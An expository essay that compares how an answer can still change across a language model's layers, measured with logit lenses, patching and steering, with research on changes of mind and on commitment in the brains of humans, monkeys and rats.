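# When a language model can still change its mind within one forward pass

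## One forward pass and how a decision is read from it

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how probable every possible continuation is. Given the words "The capital of Illinois is", a competent model puts most of the probability on Springfield. The computation runs through a fixed series of layers, and researchers can check which city is ahead after any of them. Chicago, which is bigger and far better known, may be ahead partway through, with Springfield overtaking it only in later layers. *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes* (Hu, Lepori and Franke, 2025) reports this pattern on average across 42 questions of this kind in one mid-sized model.

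You can't tell this from the reply, which is "Springfield" either way. Whether the model could still have answered "Chicago", and up to which layer, depends on what the layers do, so this section goes through the forward pass in order.

### From tokens to scores

The model first cuts the text into tokens, the units of its fixed vocabulary. A token is often a whole word, but Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four, as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) note in *PatchLens*. Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, and every layer then updates the vector at every position. Gemma-3-4B-it, the small Google model that Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) study in *MicroLens*, has 34 layers and vectors of 2,560 numbers. The number of layers does not closely follow a model's size. Of the models that Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) compare in *The Hard Decision Layer*, the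 Llama model with 8 billion parameters has 32 layers and the Granite model with 2 billion has 40, so how far along a pass is at layer 20 depends on the model.

Each layer begins with attention, which brings in information from other positions. The model will predict the next token from the last position, which holds "is". The vector there starts out encoding little beyond that word, so anything about Illinois has to reach it through attention. A layer runs several attention heads in parallel. Each head compares the vector at the current position with itself and with the vectors at earlier positions, but never with later ones. It turns these comparisons into weights that sum to one and mixes information from those positions in those proportions. The feed-forward step then takes the resulting vector at each position and computes something new from it, without using any other position.

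Both steps add their results to the vector and leave what was there in place. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. If h(l) is the vector at one position after layer l, and a(l) and f(l) are the outputs of that layer's attention and feed-forward steps, then

h(l) = h(l − 1) + a(l) + f(l)

and the final vector is the token's original vector plus everything the layers have added since.

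A later layer can't erase what an earlier one wrote, so it can change the model's mind only by adding something that cancels or outweighs it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some attention heads and feed-forward units do cancel information, by writing the negative of what they read. Each layer also runs only once per pass, in order, so layer 12 can't use anything that layer 20 computes in the same pass.

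After the last layer, the model rescales the vector (the final normalisation) and multiplies it by an output matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. That completes one forward pass, and software outside the network then uses the probabilities to pick a token.

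### The margin between two answers

Nothing stops anyone from applying the final normalisation and the output matrix earlier, to the vector as it stands after layer l. Call Springfield A and Chicago B, and let u(A) and u(B) be their rows in the output matrix. The margin at layer l is the difference between their scores there:

m(l) = score(A, l) − score(B, l) = [u(A) − u(B)] · norm(h(l))

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. A positive m(l) means Springfield leads Chicago, and a negative one means the reverse. Hu and colleagues use the difference between the two log-probabilities, which equals m(l) because the softmax total is the same for both tokens and cancels in the subtraction. So e to the power m(l) gives the odds of Springfield against Chicago at that layer.

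Take an invented model with five layers:

| Layer | Score of Springfield | Score of Chicago | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 3.1 | 4.9 | −1.8 |
| 3 | 4.6 | 5.8 | −1.2 |
| 4 | 7.4 | 6.5 | +0.9 |
| 5 | 10.2 | 7.1 | +3.1 |

Chicago's lead peaks after layer 2, at odds of about six to one. Layer 3 shrinks that lead, and Springfield moves ahead between layers 3 and 4. The lead doesn't change again, and the pass ends with Springfield ahead by about 22 to one. Chicago's score never falls; it loses because Springfield's grows faster. Someone who recorded only the leading answer would date the change to layer 4, although the margin starts moving towards Springfield at layer 3.

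The margin compares two tokens and ignores the rest of the vocabulary. At layer 2, the top-scoring token might be "the", with both cities scoring far lower. This is especially likely in early layers, where *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) finds that frequent tokens dominate the top predictions. Names that take several tokens also complicate the comparison, so Hu and colleagues score only the first token of each answer.

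The model also scores tokens rather than meanings. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) gives the example of a prompt in which a programmer has reproduced a crash "and filed a". Qwen3.5-2B scores "bug" 20.37 higher than "insect" as the next token, a probability ratio of roughly 700 million to one. Every sense of "bug" shares a single row of the output matrix, so the number alone can't show how much of that lead comes from the software sense and how much from the insect sense.

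### Reading a layer as if it were the last

This method of scoring tokens from an intermediate layer is called the logit lens and dates from 2020. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) describe the assumption behind it in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. The true output depends on h(l) plus the sum of everything the later layers add, and the logit lens sets that sum to zero. So a reading of Chicago at layer 2 means that the model would favour Chicago if layers 3 to 5 contributed nothing. But those layers do contribute, and training does not require layer 2 to keep its information in a format that suits the output matrix.

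The lens clearly fails in some models. On a sample text, Belrose and colleagues got no interpretable predictions from GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top token was often the input token in more than half the layers. Even sensible-looking readings can be systematically biased towards some tokens. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the average reading differed from the average final output by 4 to 5 bits, which is a large gap.

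Their remedy, the tuned lens, applies a learned matrix and offset to h(l) at each layer before the output step. Training adjusts these, with the model frozen, until the resulting probabilities match the model's final ones as closely as possible. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026), a learned map of this kind raises decoding accuracy in the middle layers from 0.05–0.08 to 0.30–0.36, and the computation behind one completion becomes visible six layers earlier than under the raw lens. The model was the same both times, so this six-layer difference comes from the lens and makes it harder to date a decision to a particular layer.

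The tuned lens is trained to predict the model's final answer, which gives it a bias of its own that is a problem for studying changes of mind. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found that on prompts with an unspoken intermediate step, the tuned lens tends to "skip ahead" to the output and miss the step. It could in principle miss a temporary lead for Chicago in the same way. Their alternative, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change at layer l shifts the model's present and later outputs, averaged over a thousand prompts, and uses that average to read the vector. It therefore picks up words that the vector tends to make the model produce later, as well as words the model is about to produce.

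A reversal that appears under more than one lens probably comes from the model rather than the lens. Even then, it shows only what someone could read out at a layer. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a large survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) urge researchers to think carefully about what they can conclude from the presence of information in a network. Researchers need an intervention to determine whether the later layers use what the lens picks up.

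### Changing a layer and watching the output

Activation patching takes three passes. In Lincroft and colleagues' example, the experimenter runs "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves the internal vectors, then runs "The Colosseum is in" and gets Rome. In the third pass, the experimenter runs the Colosseum prompt again but replaces the vector at one layer and position with the one saved from the first pass. If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, the saved vector carried enough information to produce Paris in that setting.

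*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that a component can be sufficient for an answer without being necessary. Suppose either of two components can produce the answer. Patching a working state into one of them restores the answer in a run that lacked it, but corrupting one of them in a working run changes nothing, because the other still produces the answer. Patching also detects only what differs between the two prompts. If one prompt names the Colosseum and the other names the Eiffel Tower, patching will locate the components that handle the landmark but miss those that make the answer a city.

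Zahedi and colleagues asked Gemma-3-4B-it for the capital of Russia and overwrote the vector at "Russia" with the one from a run about Japan, testing one layer at a time. The answer changed to Tokyo when they overwrote the vector at any layer up to 21, but stayed Moscow from layer 22 on.

The result shows that the relevant information from "Russia" had already reached later positions by layer 22, not that the model had settled on Moscow. In a related test, the prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the patch came from the same question about Oakland. Patching the city's position stopped working at layer 25, the same layer at which patching the last position started working. The answer could therefore still be changed at that layer, but the patch had to be made at the last position instead of the city's.

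The Dallas question also gives a clear example of a word that can be read at a position where the model doesn't use it to find the answer. From layer 23, the Jacobian lens reads "Texas" at the last position, shortly before "Austin" appears. In a set of such questions about US cities, Zahedi and colleagues replaced the part of the vector that reads as one state with the part that reads as another. The model gave the new state's capital in 92% of pairs when they did this at the city's position, but in at most 8% when they did it at the last position. On the Dallas question, the replacement at the last position made the model answer "California", a state rather than a capital.

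Steering adds a vector to the model's internal vector, whereas patching replaces it. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) ran a model on "Love" and on "Hate" and took the difference between the internal vectors at one layer. They multiplied this difference by a chosen strength and added it at the same layer while the model processed another prompt. The remaining layers then ran as usual. After "I hate you because", the steered model continued with "you are so beautiful". In GPT-2-XL, a vector for weddings had an effect when added at the first layer, worked best at layer 6 and grew weaker after that. At layer 6, more than 90% of completions were on topic, compared with about 2% without the vector. Those completions ran over many tokens, so they measure the effect of steering over many passes and can't show when a decision is made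 within a single pass.

The direction of the added vector matters as much as the layer. Zahedi and colleagues steered the model towards a different answer by adding a vector at the last position, equal in length to the one already there. This succeeded in at least 90% of cases from layers 6–8 onwards when the direction came from the output matrix, but only at layers 22–30 when it came from the Jacobian lens for the same words. An experimenter who used only the Jacobian lens vectors might have reported that steering has no effect for most of the pass.

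So a failed push may mean that the answer is fixed or that the vector was a poor one. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) starts from the observation that steering vectors are not uniformly reliable. A successful push shows that changing that layer can change the output, but not that the model ordinarily decides there. The push may also have changed much besides the answer. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) reports widespread side effects across 67 behaviours in three models.

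### One token or several

All of this describes a single pass, which yields one token. To write a sentence, the model appends the chosen token to the text and runs again. It can therefore also correct Chicago after printing it, by continuing with "no, Springfield", but this takes several more passes and leaves the mistake in the text. Revision within a pass leaves no such trace, and it has to finish within the layers the model has. The printed word is an imperfect guide to whether that revision happened. In the worked example, the final odds favour Springfield by 22 to one, but a random draw between the two cities at those odds would still print Chicago about once in 23 times.

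How late in a pass the answer can still change may depend on what is changing it. The margin may keep its sign from one layer on, the word "Illinois" may stop affecting the answer at another, and a strong enough intervention may still change the answer after both. Neuroscientists who study choice have had to draw similar distinctions between leaning towards an option, choosing it, and being committed to it so that further evidence no longer counts. A stack of layers may not have counterparts to all three, and any it does have may fall at different depths.

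## Decision bounds and changes of mind in the brain

Neuroscientists usually study these distinctions with a choice between two answers. A person or a monkey watches a patch of dots on a screen. Some of the dots move together to the left or right while the rest jump about at random, and the viewer reports which way the group is going. The share of dots that move together is called the coherence of the motion, and experimenters lower it to make the task harder. At any moment the random dots may happen to move mostly in the wrong direction, so it helps to watch for a while and add up the evidence.

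### Adding up evidence to a bound

The drift-diffusion model is a standard mathematical description of this adding-up. It follows a single number x, the evidence for "right" minus the evidence for "left" so far. This number is the decision variable. It starts at 0, and over each short interval dt it changes by

dx = v dt + s dW

The drift, v, is the average rate at which evidence builds up. It is positive when the dots move right and negative when they move left, and its magnitude is larger when more of them move together. The term s dW is noise, a random step with mean zero and variance s² dt. The choice is "right" if x reaches the upper bound, +B, first and "left" if it reaches the lower bound, −B, first. Errors occur in this model when noise carries x to the wrong bound.

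Suppose the dots are moving right, so that v is positive and +B is the correct bound. Bogacz, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, give formulas equivalent to these:

accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(−2vB/s²))

mean decision time = (B/v) tanh(vB/s²)

With v = s = B = 1 and time in seconds, the choice is correct 88% of the time and takes 0.76 seconds on average. Doubling the bound raises accuracy to 98% but lengthens the average decision to 1.9 seconds, so the height of the bound sets the trade-off between speed and accuracy. No other procedure with the same error rate is faster on average, which is one reason Bogacz and colleagues use this model as the standard for judging other models.

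They also show that x is proportional to the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which measures how much better one direction explains the evidence than the other. If both directions are equally common and every trial is equally hard, the odds that the dots are moving right are e^(2vx/s²) to one, where v here means the size of the drift. At x = 0 the odds are even. At x = 1 in the example, they are e², or about 7.4 to one, which is equivalent to the 88% given earlier. The formula holds at every level of x, not only at the bounds, so it also gives the odds at the moment when someone reverses a choice.

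Some evidence suggests that the decision variable corresponds to activity in the brain. In monkeys that answer with an eye movement, neurons in the lateral intraparietal area become more active as the animal watches the dots. In their review *Metacognition in human decision-making*, Yeung and Summerfield (2012) report that this activity builds up faster when the motion is stronger, and that the build-up ends when the monkey selects an eye movement.

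### Reversals after the hand has started to move

In the basic model, a decision is final once x reaches a bound. But people sometimes reverse choices they have already begun to act on. In *Changes of mind in decision-making*, Resulaj, Kiani and colleagues (2009) designed an experiment that makes these reversals visible.

Three people who did not know the study's purpose held the handle of a robotic arm and watched the dots for as long as they needed, up to two seconds. They answered by moving the handle to a target 20 cm away, on the left or the right. The dots vanished as soon as the hand left its starting position, so they got no new evidence during the movement. After at least 500 practice trials, each person did 1,500 more, at coherences between 0 and 51.2%.

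Most paths ran straight to a target, but in a fraction of trials the hand started towards one target and then curved round to the other. Resulaj and colleagues counted a change of mind when the path swept out more than 0.1 square centimetres on the side away from the final target. To check this criterion, they ran 400 trials in which all the dots moved together, and it picked out only two changes of mind, both obvious lapses. In the main experiment, most changes corrected an error, though some replaced a correct choice with a wrong one, and all three people were more accurate at the end of the movement than at its start.

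This is puzzling. If someone has the information to make a better choice, why not use it the first time?

Resulaj and colleagues propose that some of the information arrives too late for the initial choice. Signals from the eye take time to reach the neurons that accumulate evidence, and a decision takes time to become a movement. They estimated from reaction times that these delays total 300 to 400 milliseconds. Suppose the delays total 350 milliseconds and the hand starts to move 800 milliseconds after the dots appear. The initial choice rests on the first 450 milliseconds of the display. Evidence from the last 350 milliseconds comes too late to affect the hand's initial direction but can still affect where the hand ends up.

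Resulaj and colleagues tested this using the randomness of the dots, which makes the motion a little stronger or weaker from one moment to the next, even at a fixed coherence. They measured these fluctuations and averaged them over trials. Early fluctuations tended to favour the initial choice, while those in the last few hundred milliseconds had little bearing on it. When people changed their minds, the early support for the initial choice was weaker, and the late fluctuations favoured the final choice.

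The reversals were tied to how the dots moved just before the hand did. That counts against the explanations that people reconsidered evidence they had already used, or that they mixed up the targets and then corrected the mistake, because neither would produce such a link.

### The change-of-mind bound

Resulaj and colleagues extended the model. After x reaches +B, it keeps changing as the pipeline evidence comes in. The choice switches to "left" if x falls to a second level, the change-of-mind bound, before a deadline. Otherwise it stays "right". The rule after an initial "left" is the mirror image.

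With the first bound scaled to 1, the best-fitting change-of-mind bounds for the three people were about −0.48, −0.77 and −0.96, all on the far side of zero. So the total evidence had to favour the other answer by a clear amount before they changed their minds; late evidence that only cancelled the early evidence wasn't enough. Two of the three used all the evidence in the pipeline, and the third stopped after about two-thirds of it.

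The extended model also explains why errors were corrected most often at intermediate motion strengths. To reverse a wrong choice, x has to move from one side to the other in a few hundred milliseconds, which takes strong evidence. Weak motion rarely provides that evidence. Very strong motion would, but then there are few initial errors to correct.

Reaching the first bound therefore determines which way the hand first moves, but the answer can still change. If commitment means that further evidence no longer affects the choice, then commitment in this model happens later, when x reaches the change-of-mind bound or time runs out.

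In a second experiment by Resulaj and colleagues, participants didn't choose when to move. They heard a series of beeps and had to start moving on the fourth. They still changed their minds, again in line with late evidence. In the model for this experiment, however, accumulation stops once x reaches a bound, so only trials in which x was still between the bounds can end in a change of mind. Resulaj and colleagues reason that a person who doesn't choose when to move accepts the evidence as sufficient by reaching the bound. The word "bound" therefore refers to a level that triggers an action in one model and a level that ends the decision in the other.

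### Why the second bound lies past neutral

The example with v = s = B = 1 and 0.35 seconds of pipeline evidence shows why 0 is a poor place to put the change-of-mind bound, even though the evidence stops favouring the initial choice at x = 0.

At x = 0, the initial choice and the new one are equally likely to be right, so half of the switches made there correct an error and half create one. At x = −0.5, the odds are e^(2 × 0.5), or about 2.7 to one, against the initial choice, so switching there corrects about 2.7 errors for every one it creates.

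The same result follows from counting trials. Let d be the distance from the first bound to the change-of-mind bound, and T the time that the pipeline evidence lasts. The probability that x covers that distance in time is

P = Φ((uT − d)/(s√T)) + e^(2ud/s²) Φ((−uT − d)/(s√T))

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and u is the drift towards the change-of-mind bound. The true direction of the dots pulls x towards that bound after an error, so u = +1, and away from it after a correct choice, so u = −1. With these values, a reversal is e^(2d) times as likely after an error as after a correct choice.

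With the change-of-mind bound at 0, d is 1 and a reversal is e², or about 7.4, times as likely after an error as after a correct choice. Correct choices are also 7.4 times as common as errors, so reversals undo correct choices as often as they fix errors. With the bound at −0.5, d is 1.5 and a reversal is e³, or about 20, times as likely after an error. Reversals then fix errors about 2.7 times (20/7.4) as often as they undo correct choices. The length of the pipeline affects the number of reversals but not this ratio.

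The initial choice is correct in 8,808 of the 10,000 trials and wrong in the other 1,192. The table compares the two bounds with a third rule, which is to wait for all the pipeline evidence and then choose the side x is on.

| Rule | Errors corrected | New errors | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch when x reaches 0 | 261 | 261 | 88.1% |
| Switch when x reaches −0.5 | 52 | 19 | 88.4% |
| Wait for all the evidence, then follow the sign of x | 162 | 99 | 88.7% |

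Switching at 0 reverses 522 choices but doesn't improve accuracy, because it happens before the rest of the evidence arrives. In half of those trials, x would have ended up back on its original side. The bound at −0.5 reverses far fewer choices, mostly correctly, and improves accuracy by about a third of a percentage point, which is about half the gain from waiting.

So a bound past neutral is more accurate than one at neutral, but it still isn't the most accurate rule. Resulaj and colleagues rejected the waiting rule as a description of what people do. It predicts too many changes of mind and puts them all at the end of the evidence, whereas some hands in their experiment turned early. The example is also simpler than their task, in which trials varied in difficulty, so a given level of x did not correspond to fixed odds.

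### What a reversal costs

In *Motor Effort Alters Changes of Mind in Sensorimotor Decision Making*, Burk, Ingram and colleagues (2014) tested whether people settle for less accuracy than the evidence allows partly because redirecting the hand takes effort. The further the hand has moved towards one target, the further it has to travel to reach the other, so it may make sense to turn early or not at all.

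The researchers trained four people over several weeks, then varied the effort needed to reverse a choice by placing the targets at 15, 30 or 45 degrees. A virtual wedge just beyond the starting point forced the hand to pass on one side or the other, which made the initial choice unambiguous. Across the group, people changed their minds less often when the targets were further apart, and three of the four showed the effect individually. The reduction reached 90% in some cases, but people changed their minds in only 1–5% of trials even when doing so took the least effort.

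Initial choices hardly changed in speed or accuracy. The cost seems to have affected only how people used the evidence that came in afterwards, which is hard to explain if a change of mind depends only on the final balance of evidence.

Another condition weakens the finding, because a force that resisted the hand when it crossed between the targets made no significant difference to the number of reversals. Burk and colleagues suggest that the force may have been too weak, but something other than effort, such as the shape of the path, may matter. They are also inconsistent about the mechanism. In their abstract, they attribute the drop to a more demanding change-of-mind bound and less time for late evidence, but in their results section they report a less demanding bound and less time. They acknowledge in their discussion that the data can't separate the effects of a more demanding bound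 from those of less time, because either one reduces the number of reversals.

### Early evidence that still counts

The original account also predicts, incorrectly, that early evidence has no further influence on whether the person changes their mind after an initial choice. In this account, x always equals B at the moment of an initial "right", so trials with strong and weak early evidence are in the same state at that point.

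In *An initial 'snapshot' of sensory information biases the likelihood and speed*, Turner, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2022) had four people judge which of two flickering grey squares was brighter, each over a very large number of trials. The squares stayed on for 1.5 seconds after the first answer, and people could change it. They did so in about 24% of trials. They corrected an error in 18.5% of all trials and changed a correct answer to a wrong one in 5.4%, which raised accuracy from 67% to 80%.

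The brightness of each square varied randomly every 13 milliseconds, so the experimenters could trace the influence of single frames. When the first frame strongly supported the initial answer, people were less likely to reverse it, and slower when they did. Later evidence predicted reversals better, but in the original model the first frame should have had no further effect once the evidence reached the bound. The proposed fix lets the drift vary between trials, partly because the first frame briefly biases how fast later evidence builds up. Trials that reach the same bound can then differ in how easily they reverse.

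### Reversals without new evidence

Some reversals pose a more basic challenge to the pipeline account because they happen after all the evidence in the pipeline should have been processed. In *Changes-of-mind in the absence of new post-decision evidence*, Atiya, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2020) showed eleven people dots for a fixed 800 milliseconds and asked them to answer only after the dots had disappeared. Each person did 2,400 trials, answering by moving a mouse cursor to one of two corners of the screen.

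Participants changed their minds in 3% of trials. Of these reversals, 72% came more than 450 milliseconds after the dots disappeared, later than earlier work had allowed for delayed evidence to have an effect. The reversals were most common after slow initial responses, whereas previous studies had linked them to fast ones, as one would expect if people act before all the evidence is in.

Atiya and colleagues explain this with a model of neural populations. One population favours "left" and another "right", and each suppresses the other, so the circuit normally settles into a state in which one side wins. A third population tracks uncertainty. It becomes more active the longer the other two compete, and it excites both equally. Enough of this feedback removes the two winning states and leaves a single state of indecision. When the feedback fades, the winning states return, and the side that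 was behind may now win. Slow responses and reversals occur together in this model because both result from high uncertainty.

The experiment is better evidence for the reversals than for this mechanism. It did not measure participants' uncertainty, which appears only in the model. In simulations, changes of mind occurred only after slow responses, but real participants sometimes changed their minds after fast ones. Participants could also still remember the dots after they disappeared from the screen. Resulaj and colleagues had already noted that their account would need extending to cover changes of mind that depend on memory retrieval.

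Pure noise is a less likely explanation. In the drift-diffusion model, noise that reverses a choice after all the evidence is in moves the choice away from the better-supported answer, so it should create more errors than it corrects. But Atiya and colleagues found more corrections than new errors at coherences of 12.8% and 25.6%. Some information about the dots must still have been guiding the reversals, even if it was no longer arriving from the eye.

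Models with competing populations may also work better when there are more than two options. *A Multiple-Choice Task with Changes of Mind* reports reversals in people choosing between two or among four directions of motion. A competitive network that kept processing evidence after the initial choice reproduced these reversals, but a simple race model, in which evidence for each option accumulates separately, did not.

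### Recordings from inside the human brain

The studies described so far infer the decision variable from hand movements, cursor movements and key presses. Goueytes, Stockart and colleagues (2025, *Evidence accumulation in the pre-supplementary motor area and insula drives confidence*) looked for it directly in the brain activity of patients with epilepsy who had electrodes implanted deep in their brains before surgery. The patients judged the direction of moving dots, answered with a mouse and rated their confidence.

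The researchers looked for places where activity rose after the dots appeared and rose faster when the patient decided sooner, as an accumulating decision variable would. Of 102 recording channels that responded to the dots, 41 showed this pattern. The link between activity and decision time was strongest before the decision in the pre-supplementary motor area, at the front of the brain's movement-planning areas, and after the decision in the insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain. Activity in the insula also continued to track confidence after the decision.

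Patients changed their minds in about 10% of trials. In both regions, activity rose before the cursor turned back, much as it did before an initial decision in other trials. Goueytes and colleagues take this to mean that a change of mind is a new decision, produced by continued accumulation of evidence. That fits the idea of a second bound and suggests that the brain may not use exactly the same tissue before and after a choice.

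The link to reversals is tentative, though. When the researchers restricted this comparison to the channels that looked like accumulators, they found no significant effect, possibly because there were so few changes of mind. No patient had enough responsive channels in both regions to test the difference between the regions statistically. The recordings also couldn't distinguish evidence for "left" from evidence for "right", so they don't show whether the decision variable crossed from one side to the other. The dots stayed on the screen while the patients moved the mouse, so new evidence kept arriving after the initial decision, and the recordings do not identify a point at which it stopped affecting the choice.

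## Commitment in the brain and evidence that arrives after it

To find when evidence stops affecting a choice, experimenters have to keep presenting it and check when it no longer makes a difference. This is hard because that point may come well before the answer, and at a different time on each trial. Researchers at Princeton have done it in rats, and their work also helps to distinguish leaning towards an option from choosing it and from being committed to it.

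### Leaning, choosing and being committed

Rats often start preparing to move to one side before they have heard any evidence, because of what happened on earlier trials. Luo, Kim and colleagues (2025) found signs of this in *Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions*. A rat that is leaning left hasn't made its choice yet, and the sounds that follow can still lead it to choose right.

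In the experiment by Resulaj and colleagues, late evidence could still reverse a choice that a person had begun to act on, so people could make a choice before they were committed to it.

Leaning and commitment are harder for an observer to tell apart. Suppose a rat has heard twelve clicks from the left and seven from the right, and must report the side with more clicks once the sound ends. Its brain activity may favour left equally strongly on two such trials, even though a run of clicks from the right would change its answer on only one of them. The rat has committed on the other trial, but the strength of its lean doesn't show which trial that is.

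Commitment can also come before any visible choice. If a rat isn't allowed to answer until the sound ends, it may settle on left halfway through and then wait.

### The click-counting task

Luo and colleagues used a task of this kind. A rat starts a trial by putting its nose in a central port and must keep it there for 1.5 seconds. After 0.5 to 1.3 seconds, loudspeakers on its left and right begin to play clicks at random times, averaging 40 per second in total. The two sides average 39 clicks and 1 click per second on the easiest trials, and 26 and 14 on the hardest. The clicks continue for 0.2 to 1 second, until the waiting period ends. The rat then turns to one side and gets water if more clicks came from that side.

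The random timing is useful because the researchers know exactly when each piece of evidence arrived. They can measure how the brain responds to a click and how its activity changes between clicks. The rat can't answer early, so if it decides early, the researchers can test whether it still uses the clicks that follow.

The researchers implanted probes in 12 rats and recorded from six connected regions of the frontal cortex and the striatum, a structure beneath the cortex that helps select actions. Each probe picked up an average of 318 neurons per session. The analysis used only neurons that fired at reliably different rates before left and right choices, typically about a tenth of the total.

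### From input-driven to autonomous dynamics

Luo and colleagues then trained an artificial neural network to summarise the recorded activity at each moment with a few numbers, z, and to learn how those numbers change:

dz/dt = F(z, u) + noise

Here u stands for the clicks arriving at that moment. When there are none, u is 0, and F(z, 0) describes how the state changes by itself, which is called the autonomous dynamics. The difference F(z, u) − F(z, 0) is the additional change that the clicks cause, which is called the input-driven dynamics.

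Two numbers were enough to describe the activity well. Early in a trial, the autonomous dynamics were slow, and the state moved towards left or right mainly in response to the clicks. Later, the autonomous dynamics drove most of the movement, and the clicks had little influence on where the state went. The direction of movement also turned by nearly 90 degrees.

A ball on a table behaves similarly. While it is on the table, it moves only when someone taps it, and taps from opposite sides can cancel out. Once it rolls over the edge, it falls by itself, at right angles to the direction of the taps.

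In the brain, a direction is a pattern of activity across many neurons. When the direction turns, the neurons that best showed the accumulating evidence may not be the ones that best show the settled choice. Someone who tracked only the evidence pattern could see activity level off and miss the change in the choice pattern.

Earlier models of the underlying circuits also allow for a settled state, but their autonomous dynamics matter from the start, because they hold the activity on or near a line while evidence accumulates. When Luo and colleagues restricted their network so that it could represent only these earlier models, it fitted the recordings less well across the 27 sessions with enough neurons and trials for the comparison. In 21 of those sessions, two numbers described the activity significantly better than one, and the finding of a turn comes from these sessions.

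In the rats, a shift from input-driven to autonomous dynamics suggested a way to tell when a rat committed to a decision on an individual trial. Researchers could look for the same shift across the layers of a language model.

### Inferring the time of commitment

For this, Luo and colleagues used a simpler model, in which z is a single number that follows the drift-diffusion model and ignores later clicks once it reaches a bound. The new feature is that each neuron changes how it represents z at that moment:

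firing rate = h(w z + b)

The function h keeps the rate positive, and b covers influences unrelated to the decision. The weight w has one value before z reaches a bound and another afterwards. One neuron is too noisy to show when the switch happens, but in this model all the neurons switch together, so a large group can reveal it. The inferred time of commitment is when the model's probability that z has reached a bound is above 80%.

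These times varied widely and weren't tied to the start or end of the clicks. Some came more than a second before the rat moved, so they don't simply mark the start of a movement.

Luo and colleagues tested whether the rats stopped using the clicks at the inferred time of commitment. They took the 9,397 trials with at least 0.2 seconds of sound both before and after that time, lined them up by it, and used logistic regression to estimate how much the clicks at each moment influenced the final choice. Clicks before the inferred time had a clear influence, but the weight of the clicks dropped to zero immediately after it.

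The drop is visible only when the trials are lined up this way, because averaging across different commitment times makes it look gradual. Suppose a rat commits after 0.3 seconds on a third of trials, after 0.5 seconds on another third and after 0.7 seconds on the rest. The clicks stop influencing the choice abruptly on every trial, but their average weight across trials falls from full to two-thirds, then one-third, then zero. With a continuous spread of commitment times, the average declines smoothly, which is what Luo and colleagues saw when they lined up the trials by the start of the clicks.

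### How far the test goes

The inferred commitment time isn't fully independent of the result it is supposed to predict, because Luo and colleagues estimated it from the rat's final choice as well as from the neurons and the clicks. If a rat goes left even though the last few clicks favoured right, commitment becomes more probable under a model in which later clicks can't affect a committed choice. The trials counted as committed will therefore include slightly too many in which late clicks didn't matter, which could hide a small remaining influence of those clicks.

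The problem is probably modest, because the clicks and the choice alone give only a rough estimate of the time of commitment, and most of the precision comes from the neural activity. A later study from the same laboratory, *Brain-wide coordination of internal signals during decision-making* (Bondy, Charlton and colleagues, 2025), reduces the concern further. It estimated the time of commitment on each trial from the clicks and neural activity without using that trial's choice, although choices had helped to fit the model. The influence of the clicks again ended abruptly at the time inferred from activity in the primary motor cortex.

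A second limit is that the average click rates stayed the same throughout each trial, so the test shows only that rats ignored ordinary random variation in the clicks after the inferred time. A sudden long burst from the other side would be much stronger evidence, and a rat that ignores ordinary variation might still respond to it.

Luo and colleagues could also infer a commitment time on only 34.7% of trials, or about 19,000 of 55,057. On the others, the rat may not have committed before the clicks ended, or it may have committed without the recording showing it. Rats were less accurate on those trials, and the evidence tended to be weaker, as one would expect if z often failed to reach a bound. But undetected commitments are likely part of the explanation too. When Bondy and colleagues recorded many regions at once, they detected commitment on 48% of trials from the primary motor cortex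 but on only 33% from the dorsomedial frontal cortex. The rats and the trials were the same, so the difference must come from how clearly each region's activity shows commitment. We therefore can't assume that the rat remained uncommitted on every trial where Luo and colleagues inferred no time.

Monkeys show a similar change in activity, though the evidence that it marks commitment is weaker. Thura, Cabana and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated neural dynamics of sensorimotor decisions and actions*, had two monkeys watch 15 tokens jump one by one from a central circle to one of two targets. The monkeys could guess at any time which target would end up with more. One component of their brain activity followed the changing evidence during deliberation, and later reflected only which target the monkey had picked. But the researchers estimated when the monkeys committed by subtracting 280 milliseconds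 from the start of the movement, and didn't test whether tokens that jumped after that time still affected the choice.

### Whether the whole brain commits at once

A rat gives one answer per trial, but the regions of its brain needn't all settle on it at the same time or with the same firmness. In *Neural population dynamics underlying evidence accumulation in multiple rat brain regions*, DePasquale, Brody and Pillow (2024) compared three regions using recordings from rats that did the same click task. They fitted a separate model of accumulation to each region. In simplified form, the accumulated evidence a changes by

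da = λ a dt + clicks + noise

If λ is negative, old evidence fades, so late clicks count for more. If λ is positive, any lead grows on its own, so early clicks count for more.

The frontal orienting fields, an area of the rat's frontal cortex, had a positive λ and a low bound, so the accumulated evidence there tended to reach the bound early in the trial and stay at it. The anterior dorsal striatum had a slightly negative λ and weighed all the clicks almost equally.

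DePasquale and colleagues then looked for provisional reversals, moments when the evidence they inferred from the neurons switched from favoring one side to favoring the other. To exclude brief fluctuations, they required the evidence to stay on each side for at least 50 milliseconds and to reach a minimum strength. These reversals were most common in the anterior dorsal striatum and rarest in the frontal orienting fields.

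The clicks rarely explain the reversals, because the side with more clicks so far seldom changed during a trial. Yet the reversals seem to be more than noise in the recordings. Rats were correct on 85% of trials with a reversal in the striatum and 76% of trials without one, so these reversals may often have corrected a bad start. Rats also responded more slowly when a reversal in the striatum came near the end of the clicks.

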